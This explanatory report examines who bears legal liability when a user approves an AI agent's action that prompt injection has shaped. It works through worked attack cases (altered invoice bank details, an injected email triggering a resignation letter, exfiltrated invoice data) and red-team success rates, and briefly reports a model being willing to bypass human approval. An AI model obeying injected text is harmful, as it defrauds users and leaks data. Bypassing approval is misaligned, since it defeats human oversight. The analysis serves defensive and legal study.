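# Who is responsible when a user approves an AI agent's action that malicious content has shaped

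## What happens when a user approves an action that hidden text has shaped?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as sending messages, paying bills or changing files. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky step. However, the web pages, emails and files an agent reads can contain instructions hidden by a stranger, which can lead the agent to propose something harmful during an ordinary task. If the user approves it, money may go to a fraudster, files may disappear or private data may leak, and someone has to bear the loss.

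Four parties could be responsible. The user gives the agent its task and approves its actions. The tool vendor builds and offers the agent, including its permissions and the approval prompt, the screen where the user allows or refuses an action. The model provider supplies the AI model inside the agent. The vendor and the model provider are sometimes the same company, as when OpenAI sells an agent that runs on its own model. The content author wrote the malicious text.

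### From the task to the loss

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the outside material as one run of text and predicts how that text should continue. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that nothing in this process reliably separates the instructions from the outside material. Programmers can set up a database so that it never executes the contents of a form as a command, but David C doubts that anyone will prevent prompt injection as completely in language models.

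Much of what matters legally happens before the user types anything. The tool vendor has decided which tools the agent can use, which actions need approval and what the approval prompt displays. The model provider has trained the model, usually with some resistance to injected instructions. Neither company can know which email will carry the next attack, but the general danger is well known. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls it an open research problem and compares it to phishing. David C reports that even experienced web developers often misunderstand the problem, so a small tool vendor may know less about it, though whether it should have known more is a separate question.

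Users have some control over the risk because they set the task and choose which accounts and files to connect. OpenAI advises them to give narrow instructions, because broad ones, such as to go through all their emails and do whatever is needed, make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

Next the agent reads outside content. Only the person who wrote the hidden text knows what it is for, though they often don't know whose agent will read it. The user has probably not seen the text, because they delegated the work to avoid reading everything. The two companies have technical defenses that the user lacks. OpenAI, for example, runs automated monitors that look for injections. A tool vendor can also restrict the agent's permissions whenever it reads text from strangers. David C recommends this rule, saying that software reading email from random outsiders should not have access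 to privileged tools.

If the injection works, the model recommends a new step and the surrounding software prepares to carry it out. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds the model provider responsible for how the model responds to its input, and the agent's builder responsible for accepting the recommendation and activating the tools. The distinction is useful, but it describes an engineering relationship, and no court is bound to follow it.

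An agent does not always ask for approval before it acts. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts the case of a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs without asking him. When an approval prompt does appear, the user regains control for the first time since setting the task. Only the user knows what they actually wanted, but they know little about the action beyond what is on the screen. OpenAI tells users to check carefully before confirming, but people often don't check carefully enough to stop an attack.

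A proposed action does no harm until the user approves it and the agent carries it out. The user is often the party who knew least about what was happening, but is easily seen as the person who caused the loss because their approval was the last and most visible step before the agent acted.

### What the approval prompt shows

How much the user could have known depends on what the approval prompt shows. A *full prompt* shows the action's real details and the source of the instruction, while a *summary prompt* shows only the agent's own description. If hidden text in an invoice has replaced a supplier's bank details, a summary prompt might read "Pay invoice 4471". A full prompt would give the amount, the payee and the account number, and state that the account number came from text inside an emailed attachment. The summary is also less reliable because the hidden text has misled the agent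 that writes it.

Products on the market fall at many points between these two. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. The default prompts of ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, so users have to guess what they are approving. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, displays the raw command, which few people other than programmers can judge. GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary first and lets the user open the details. None of the 21 products let users label sources as trusted or untrusted, so prompts that identify where an instruction came from are probably still rare.

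The Model Context Protocol (2024), an industry standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends fuller prompts but does not require them. It provides that applications "SHOULD" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the actual inputs before sending them. One stated reason is to prevent data leaks. The same list uses "MUST" for other duties, such as checking inputs on the server, so the weaker word looks deliberate.

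Even a prompt that shows an action's exact details can give the user too little information to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An injected note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues tested screens that showed a short description, the exact details, or those details plus the user's original instruction and a log of every step. Participants approved fewer harmful requests as the screens showed more information. A prompt for this kind of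 action is therefore complete only if it includes the relevant history.

### The running case

This report compares the legal rules using three variants of one example. In each variant, the tool vendor and the model provider are separate companies, the content author is a stranger to everyone else, an approval prompt appears, and the agent does what the user approved. Sums are in dollars, pounds or euros, depending on the law under discussion.

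| Variant | What the user approves | What the hidden text has changed | The loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (payment) | A consumer approves "Pay invoice 4471" | The bank details | The consumer loses 8,000 to a fraudster |
| B (deleted files) | A consumer approves a "clean-up" of stored files | The list of folders to delete | The consumer needs 3,000 to restore a family photo archive |
| C (leaked customer data) | An employee of a small firm approves a message | The contents of the message | The firm's customers lose 40,000 |

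Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, describes a hypothetical case close to variant A, in which a microbusiness's agent settles routine invoices and obeys hidden text containing new bank details. The owner approves nothing personally, whereas the consumer in variant A clicks to approve the payment, which changes the argument about whether the consumer authorised it. The loss here is also pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to a person or damage to property, and courts are more reluctant to award compensation for it.

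In variant B the loss consisted of valuable data, and legal systems disagree about whether data counts as property. In variant C the agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside, a combination that the law firm KTS Law singles out as especially dangerous. Unlike in the other variants, the people harmed are customers who never used the agent or saw a prompt. The employee who approved the action has lost nothing directly. Because employers are ordinarily liable for their employees' carelessness at work, the customers would usually claim against the employer.

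### The basic rules of civil liability

Civil liability decides whether a person who has suffered a loss can make someone else pay for it. The AI agent cannot be the defendant. In law, an "agent" is normally a person who agrees to act for another, and software is not a person and cannot agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a public body whose AI agent follows a poisoned instruction and refunds the wrong person, and expects courts to treat the system as the instrument of the body that deployed it. This helps to identify a human or corporate defendant, but it does not settle how that defendant shares the loss with the companies that supplied the agent.

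Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In variant A, the consumer suing the tool vendor must show that the vendor owed them a duty of care in designing the approval prompt, that showing only "Pay invoice 4471" was careless, and that a better prompt would have prevented the payment. Carelessness is easier to argue if adding the account number would have cost almost nothing. The consumer must also overcome courts' reluctance to compensate pure economic loss.

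The second part of causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, requires the harm to be a sufficiently foreseeable result of the carelessness. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict exactly how an agent will go wrong. As he acknowledges, other scholars answer that foreseeing the general type of failure is enough, and prompt injection is now a well-documented type. A vendor can also argue that the user's decision to approve the action broke the causal chain between the vendor's design and the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects that argument when the developer's own design kept the user from seeing what the system was doing. A summary prompt is arguably such a design, though a user who could have opened the details but didn't is in a weaker position.

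Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The claimant typically still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks that if American courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while the standards of good practice are still forming.

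The victim's own carelessness can also limit compensation. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the blame. The older common-law rule of contributory negligence, which a few US states keep, bars recovery completely. In variants A and B the user is the victim, so a careless approval can reduce or eliminate the user's compensation. In variant C the victims are the customers, who did nothing wrong, so the employee's carelessness doesn't weaken their claims and gives them another party to sue.

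When several parties are liable, the type of liability determines who bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. In variant C, the party that fails to pay will often be the content author, who may be untraceable. Under joint and several liability, the customers can demand the whole 40,000 from any liable party, such as the tool vendor, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the customers lose the author's share if the author doesn't pay. A defendant's claim against the others, called recourse, may rest on a court's division of fault or on a contract. In June 2026, the law firm FKKS expected many early disputes over agents to be contractual, with businesses and AI vendors trying to pass responsibility to one another.

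Criminal guilt is a separate question. A court may convict the fraudster in variant A without the consumer getting the 8,000 back, and the consumer may win compensation from a company that committed no offence. The American anti-hacking laws allow both prosecution and private claims, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A regulator might fine the small firm in variant C for poor data protection, but the fine would not ordinarily compensate its customers. Moral blame is also separate from legal liability. A company that did its best can still be strictly liable, and a user can feel foolish about a click without being liable to anyone.

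### What the courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who bears the loss when a user approves an action that prompt injection has shaped. The nearest important decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts, and Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. The judges lifted an order against Perplexity because, in their view, the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly did not decide liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

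The case is weak support for the idea that an agent's act is its user's act, though tool vendors will probably cite it for that. The ruling was preliminary and, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), depended partly on Perplexity's agent reaching Amazon through the user's own computer. Perplexity's customers had also asked for the shopping that the agent did, whereas the consumer in variant A never wanted to pay a fraudster.

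Other proceedings address parts of the problem. Paganini's *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (2026) reports that a Connecticut judge barred a litigant from electronic filing for hiding instructions to AI systems in a court document. The sanction penalised the person who hid the text, but no user had approved anything and nobody was claiming compensation. In California, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint blames the company for failing to control hundreds of rogue agents, so it doesn't concern a user's misplaced consent.

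## How often do the agent's defences and the user's approval fail?

There is no ruling on an approved injection to follow, so a court hearing the running case would rely heavily on the facts, including how likely the agent was to obey the hidden text and how likely an ordinary person was to notice the result on the approval prompt. If attacks almost never succeed, a tool vendor looks careful for relying on its defences. If people approve nearly everything, a vendor looks careless for relying on user approval, and the user's mistake looks ordinary. Developers have published a good deal about how often attacks succeed, but the evidence on how often users notice them is thinner, and much of it is old.

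### Can developers remove the flaw?

In December 2025 a leading developer and a national security agency both doubted that prompt injection could be fully prevented. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type as its user would, and OpenAI trained a language model to attack that agent. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text before committing to it. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

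Writing two weeks earlier for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C drew a harder practical conclusion, that organisations should treat injection as a permanent risk and distrust any product that claims to stop it. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can always manipulate it into misusing its powers. He adds that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

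Success rates have fallen a lot since then, though the mechanism is the same. Anthropic had reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded against its browser agent 8.0% of the time when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In 2026, no attack succeeded against its successor, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. On a later set of 110 browser scenarios, Opus 5 followed the hidden instruction in 2.09% of attempts without safeguards, and no attack succeeded with them on. The Decoder responded to the first result with *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but "solved" was too strong given the attacks that later succeeded without safeguards.

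### How often attacks get through

Those later figures come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic reports several injection tests there, with results ranging from almost zero to more than half, depending on who was attacking and how often.

The most independent of them is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. Gray Swan ran public contests in which people tried to fool leading models, then kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. The benchmark uses these attacks in 37 scenarios. Their harms include unintended payments, destroyed data and leaked private information, so the scenarios are close to all three variants of the running case. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds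 at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison is a little rough because Gray Swan tested the rival models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. Even so, a tool vendor's choice of model seems to change the risk many times over. Price may soon be a weaker excuse for choosing a vulnerable model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work.

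A benchmark score depends on the attacks as well as the model, so an expert witness could accurately quote two different scores for Opus 5. According to The Decoder, the model scored 2.0% after 15 attempts when Anthropic launched it. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began running the tests with its standard content filters on. After those changes, the model's score was the 4.8% shown in the table.

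The number of attempts matters as much. VentureBeat cited the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% after about 25 attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

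A stranger is unlikely to get 200 attempts at one consumer's agent. Anthropic says the same about its own tests and adds that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but it also notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. The single-attempt rate is the natural one for the consumer in variant A, while a vendor has to consider all its customers. At 0.1%, a million malicious emails would produce around 1,000 harmful proposals, if the benchmark's attacks are typical of what criminals send. A vendor could therefore expect the failure to happen even while truthfully describing it as very rare.

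Attackers who adapt do far better than those who reuse old attacks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The latest and strongest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the rate dropped to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have such advantages, since they can't practise on the exact situation they will meet.

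In the Shade test, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handles requests when Fable 5.1's filters detect possible hacking content. About 64% of requests went to the older model, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The precaution against hacking content had made the service more vulnerable to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem. A claimant's lawyer would point out that the weakness came from how the company designed the service, and that it could have designed it differently.

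Results were better outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. In the browser tests, attackers made ten attempts at each of the 110 scenarios and succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 (2.64%). They never succeeded against "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Even if each attempt were an independent trial, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3 in 1,000. Anthropic's testers had also developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not tailor them to the newer ones.

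OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when someone types the attack directly into the chat, and higher rates when it arrives through tools and outside content. All three variants of the running case involve the second kind of attack, so a vendor that quoted only the chat figure would understate the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same applies to injection tests.

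### How often users approve

A success in these tests means the model followed the hidden instruction. In the running case, following it produces only a proposal, which the user can still refuse.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is legitimate, so even a very careful user would approve most of it. A court would want to know what share of *harmful* proposals people approve, which the 93% figure doesn't measure. Many of these users are also programmers, unlike most consumers.

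People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work for code, which a programmer can usually correct afterwards, but it is less reassuring for a bank transfer, which is harder to undo.

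Anthropic reports that it has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a filter now makes many of the decisions that users used to make. Approval can also fail because the agent bypasses it. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was slightly more willing to bypass human approval than Opus 5, but less willing than the earlier Mythos 5.

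Controlled studies of whether people notice a manipulated agent are recent and small. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of attack on six agents and 39 people, using 234 adversarial web pages. The agents were highly vulnerable, but the people also fell for many of the attacks, and the researchers concluded that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent failures. But falling for a deceptive page is not quite the same as missing a wrong detail on an approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues' experiment comparing approval screens is closer to the running case and suggests that the design of the screen matters. An approval prompt can also mislead the person reading it.

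### What older research found about warnings and automation

Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied two tendencies that can affect a user's decision to approve an action. *Habituation* means that people respond less to something they see repeatedly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations or to overlook what it does not report.

Early work on security warnings found that their form strongly affected whether users heeded them. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent imitation phishing emails to 60 participants, and 97% fell for at least one. Of those whose browser interrupted them with an active warning, 79% heeded it, but only one participant heeded a passive warning, which did not block their way. Permission screens did worse than active warnings. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 smartphone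 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and just 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had displayed to real users. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about a website's security certificate, they clicked through 70% in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The two groups of users may have differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the design of the warnings contributed. This helps a user accused of carelessness, because it makes the vendor's design a partial cause of inattention.

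Even people who respond reasonably to warnings at first heed them less with repetition. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's reactions to warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repeated exposure, recovered only partly between days, and fell again. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on participants' own phones, people also heeded the warnings less over time. Changing a warning's appearance each time slowed the decline considerably.

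Automation bias can affect even someone who is paying attention. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, although other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it. A review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), drawing largely on medicine, estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Unlike the students, who had correct instruments in front of them, a consumer looking at "Pay invoice 4471" has nothing to check the agent against.

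### How the two failure rates combine

Each time an agent reads malicious text, the chance of a loss is *p* × *a*, where *p* is the chance that the text leads the agent to propose a harmful action and *a* is the chance that the user approves that proposal. Estimates of *a* have to use harmful proposals that got past the agent's defences, since those may be more convincing than average.

Neither value is really known for everyday use. Every test exposes the agent to an attack, whereas most emails and web pages contain none, and nobody knows how often a typical consumer's agent meets one. Study participants may be more alert than someone paying bills late in the evening, or less careful because the money isn't theirs. In the table below, *p* comes from three of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, while the approval rates of 50% and 80% are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

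| Test supplying *p* | Harmful proposals per 10,000 malicious texts | Losses if the user approves 50% | Losses if the user approves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt (0.1%) | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Browser, no safeguards (2.64%) | 264 | 132 | 211 |
| Strongest coding attacker, with probes (12.80%) | 1,280 | 640 | 1,024 |

Suppose the last two columns differ because of fatigue. The user catches half of the harmful proposals when the agent asks for approval ten times a day, but only a fifth when it asks fifty times. Losses then rise by 60% in every row, although the agent resists attacks as well as before.

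Extra prompts might still help if they cover actions the agent would otherwise take without asking. For example, an agent might be ready to carry out ten harmful actions. With ten prompts a day, the vendor asks about only five of them and the user catches half of those, so on average 2.5 are stopped and 7.5 go ahead. With fifty prompts a day, the vendor asks about all ten, but the tired user catches only two, so eight go ahead. On these assumptions, asking about everything lets fewer harmful actions through only if the user still catches more than a quarter of them.

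## Does approving the action mean consenting to the harm?

A user who misses the danger and clicks "approve" has still agreed to something. In law, the click might stop the user from suing the tool vendor, bind the user to the other party in a transaction, or count as permission to enter a computer system. Different rules govern each effect, so the same click can bind the user to a seller without excusing the vendor.

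### Consent and its limits

Consent is a defence in tort. A patient who agrees to an operation cannot sue the surgeon merely for making the cut. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American common law, sets out the rules in sections 892A and 892B. American judges often follow it, though it is not legislation.

Under section 892A, consent covers only the particular conduct the person agreed to, or substantially the same conduct. If the person sets limits, the consent ends at those limits. In variant B of the running case, if the prompt listed the photo archive's folder, the deletion probably falls within the consent. If the prompt read only "clean-up", the consumer could argue that they had agreed to lose duplicates and temporary files, but not the photos.

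Consent must also come from the person whose interests are at stake, or from someone with the power to consent for them. The employee in variant C has no power to consent to a leak of customer data on the customers' behalf, so the employee's approval gives nobody a consent defence against the customers.

Section 892B deals with mistakes. Consent normally covers all the consequences of the conduct, even unexpected ones, which is hard on the user. The exception applies only if the person was substantially mistaken about the nature of the interference or the extent of the harm to expect, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation. The content author in variant A could never rely on the consumer's consent, because the author planted the false bank details to cause exactly this mistake. Whether the vendor can rely on it depends on what its prompt displayed.

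Even if the vendor used a full prompt, the consumer may still believe that the account on the screen belongs to the supplier. The consent would probably still protect the vendor, because the vendor did not know of that mistake and told the consumer nothing false. A consumer who admits to never reading the screen may not be better off, because under section 892, conduct that another person reasonably understands as consent is as effective as real willingness.

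"Pay invoice 4471" is harder to classify. The vendor would argue that a label that doesn't mention the bank account cannot misrepresent it. The consumer could answer that the label is untrue because paying a fraudster does not pay the invoice. They could also rely on section 892A, since they agreed to pay their supplier, not a stranger. The consumer's answer seems better, though the vendor would have a stronger case if users could open the full details with one click.

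A false summary, such as "Pay invoice 4471 to the supplier's usual account", misrepresents the fact that matters. The vendor will argue that it didn't know the summary was false, because the hidden text misled the model and no employee saw the sentence. That argument should fail on the wording of section 892B. Knowledge matters when a party takes advantage of a mistake it did not cause, but the rule on misrepresentation does not mention knowledge.

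The vendor's better argument is that the content author made the false statement. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives the user some support against this argument. A Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But the decision does not bind other courts, and nobody had tampered with the chatbot.

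The vendor's ignorance protects it from a claim for fraud, which requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, but it may still face a claim for a careless falsehood. Under Yao's proposal, a vendor whose interface presents a wrong recommendation with false certainty would be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the interface shows that the recommendation is uncertain and the user ignores this, he would count that against the user.

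### Knowing about the particular risk

Consent is mainly a defence to claims of intentional interference, such as trespass or the deliberate destruction of someone's property. A consumer suing a vendor over a poor approval prompt would more likely allege negligence, for which the corresponding defence is *assumption of risk*. Under section 496D of the Restatement, unless a person has expressly agreed to bear a risk, they assume it only if they know that it exists and appreciate that it is unreasonable. The test is what that person actually understood, rather than what a sensible person would have.

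The English version is the defence of *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who is willing"). It applies only if the person fully knew the nature and extent of the risk and freely accepted it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer went on drilling while a crane swung stones above his head, and one fell on him. The House of Lords held that he had not accepted the danger merely by knowing of it and continuing to work. The defence succeeded in *Morris v Murray* (1990), where a man went up in a light aircraft with a pilot he had been drinking with all afternoon.

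A consumer who has read OpenAI's warnings about prompt injection knows of the general risk, but not that someone has replaced the bank details on this invoice. They cannot discover that from a summary prompt, and even a full prompt gives only a clue, which they have to notice and interpret. A user who reads the full prompt, suspects fraud and pays anyway comes closest to assuming the risk. Oddly, this makes the defence harder to use against someone who reads nothing than against someone who reads the prompt and worries, though the careless user's inattention can still count separately as fault and reduce their compensation.

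Many American states no longer treat an implied assumption of risk as a complete bar to compensation. In California, since *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a person who knowingly takes a risk that the defendant should have guarded against usually loses only part of their compensation. The complete bar still applies where the defendant had no duty to remove the risk, as with the ordinary knocks of touch football. To rely on it, a vendor would have to argue that the risk of an agent obeying hidden text is inherent in using one. That is plausible for the model's basic vulnerability to such text, but not for an approval prompt that leaves out an account number the software already has.

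Users can also turn approvals off. Yao accepts that a waiver may support an assumption-of-risk defence if it is informed, specific and proportionate to the danger, but he would not extend this to blanket autonomy over legally significant acts. If the vendor has made autonomous operation the default, a user's failure to change the setting is weak evidence that they accepted the risk.

### Should the click count as consent anyway?

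Vendors have a serious argument that approving an action should count as consenting to the harm it causes. An approval prompt exists so that a person, not software, makes the final decision. The user knows what they wanted, can refuse without penalty and benefits from the time saved by delegating. The vendor cannot know what the user is thinking, so it has to rely on the answer it receives. If the user could disown that answer whenever a payment went wrong, the vendor would in effect be insuring every decision its customers make, and might respond by charging more or removing useful functions. Section 892 already protects people who reasonably rely on apparent consent, and clicking a button labelled "approve" is a very clear expression of consent.

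That argument works for a full prompt that an ordinary user can understand. It is much weaker for a summary prompt, because the vendor chose what the user would see. A vendor that leaves out the account number cannot reasonably treat the user's approval as agreement to that account. The click is also poor evidence of a considered choice when users approve 93% of the agent's requests, as Anthropic reports for Claude Code. The vendor can see that pattern in its own records.

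Treating the click as consent would also make the outcome all or nothing. A consumer who overlooked one digit would bear the full 8,000, even if the vendor could have prevented the loss with one more line on the screen. Comparative fault lets a court divide the loss according to both mistakes. The better rule is to treat an ordinary approval as evidence of what the user knew and how careful they were, and to allow the complete defence only against users who understood the particular danger.

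### Does the approval bind the user to the other side?

A seller who receives an order usually hasn't seen the approval prompt or the hidden text. Contract law protects that seller's reasonable reliance on the order, so the user's approval counts more against the user in a dispute with the seller than in one with the agent's vendor.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model text that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual, so an action that the user has reviewed and approved may fall outside section 14, but only because the review makes it look even more like the user's own act. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable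 to a person if it was that person's act, and the Act's official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of some errors, but it fits this problem badly because it covers mistakes made while dealing with the *other* party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 from an automated shop. It applies only if the shop's system gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods and have taken no benefit from them.

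Suppose hidden text leads a user's agent to order the wrong goods from an innocent shop, and the user approves the order after seeing a misleading screen from the agent. If the agent had clicked through a confirmation page at the shop's checkout, the shop would argue that it had offered a chance to correct the order. Under Section 10, the ordinary law of mistake would then govern the dispute. When only one party is mistaken, that law usually releases them only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The shop could therefore probably keep the sale, but a content author posing as a shop could not, because it caused the mistake.

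The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which a United Nations commission drafted for countries to enact, addresses surprising behaviour more directly. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A user who approved a full prompt would struggle to argue that the action was unexpected. If the user approved only a summary prompt, the result would depend largely on how strange the transaction looked to the other party.

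The Davos sponsorship tests these rules in a case where the user never clicked to approve, because the agent agreed to the deal while he slept. Yao, citing a *New York Times* report from March 2026, identifies the user as Sebastian Heyneman and says the agent had negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman said he could not pay the 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

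No court decided whether Heyneman owed the rest. Swiss law might have governed the deal, but under UETA the lack of human review would not by itself have prevented a contract. Under the Model Law, the agent's promise would be attributed to Heyneman, who would then have to argue that the businessman should have realised Heyneman did not expect it. A large commitment made overnight might have raised suspicion if the businessman knew he was dealing with software. If Heyneman had approved a prompt reading "Confirm Davos sponsorship, CHF 24,000", he would have had almost no defence. If the prompt had read "Confirm Davos arrangements", he would have had room to argue, though mainly against the vendor.

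Yao makes a similar distinction. He compares the agent to an independent contractor, who chooses how to reach a goal that someone else has set. He thinks a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure payment. He would hold the developer, the tool provider or the deployer liable if the agent could commit money without spending caps or a confirmation step suited to the risk. He would reduce the user's claim if the user had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments. His proposal concerns tort law, so the other party might still enforce the contract and leave the user to recover the money from the vendor.

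Attributing an act to the user does not necessarily free the vendor of responsibility. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which exposed Workday to liability. The reasoning concerns discrimination law and does not settle who is liable for approved payments, but it suggests that more than one party can be responsible for an automated decision.

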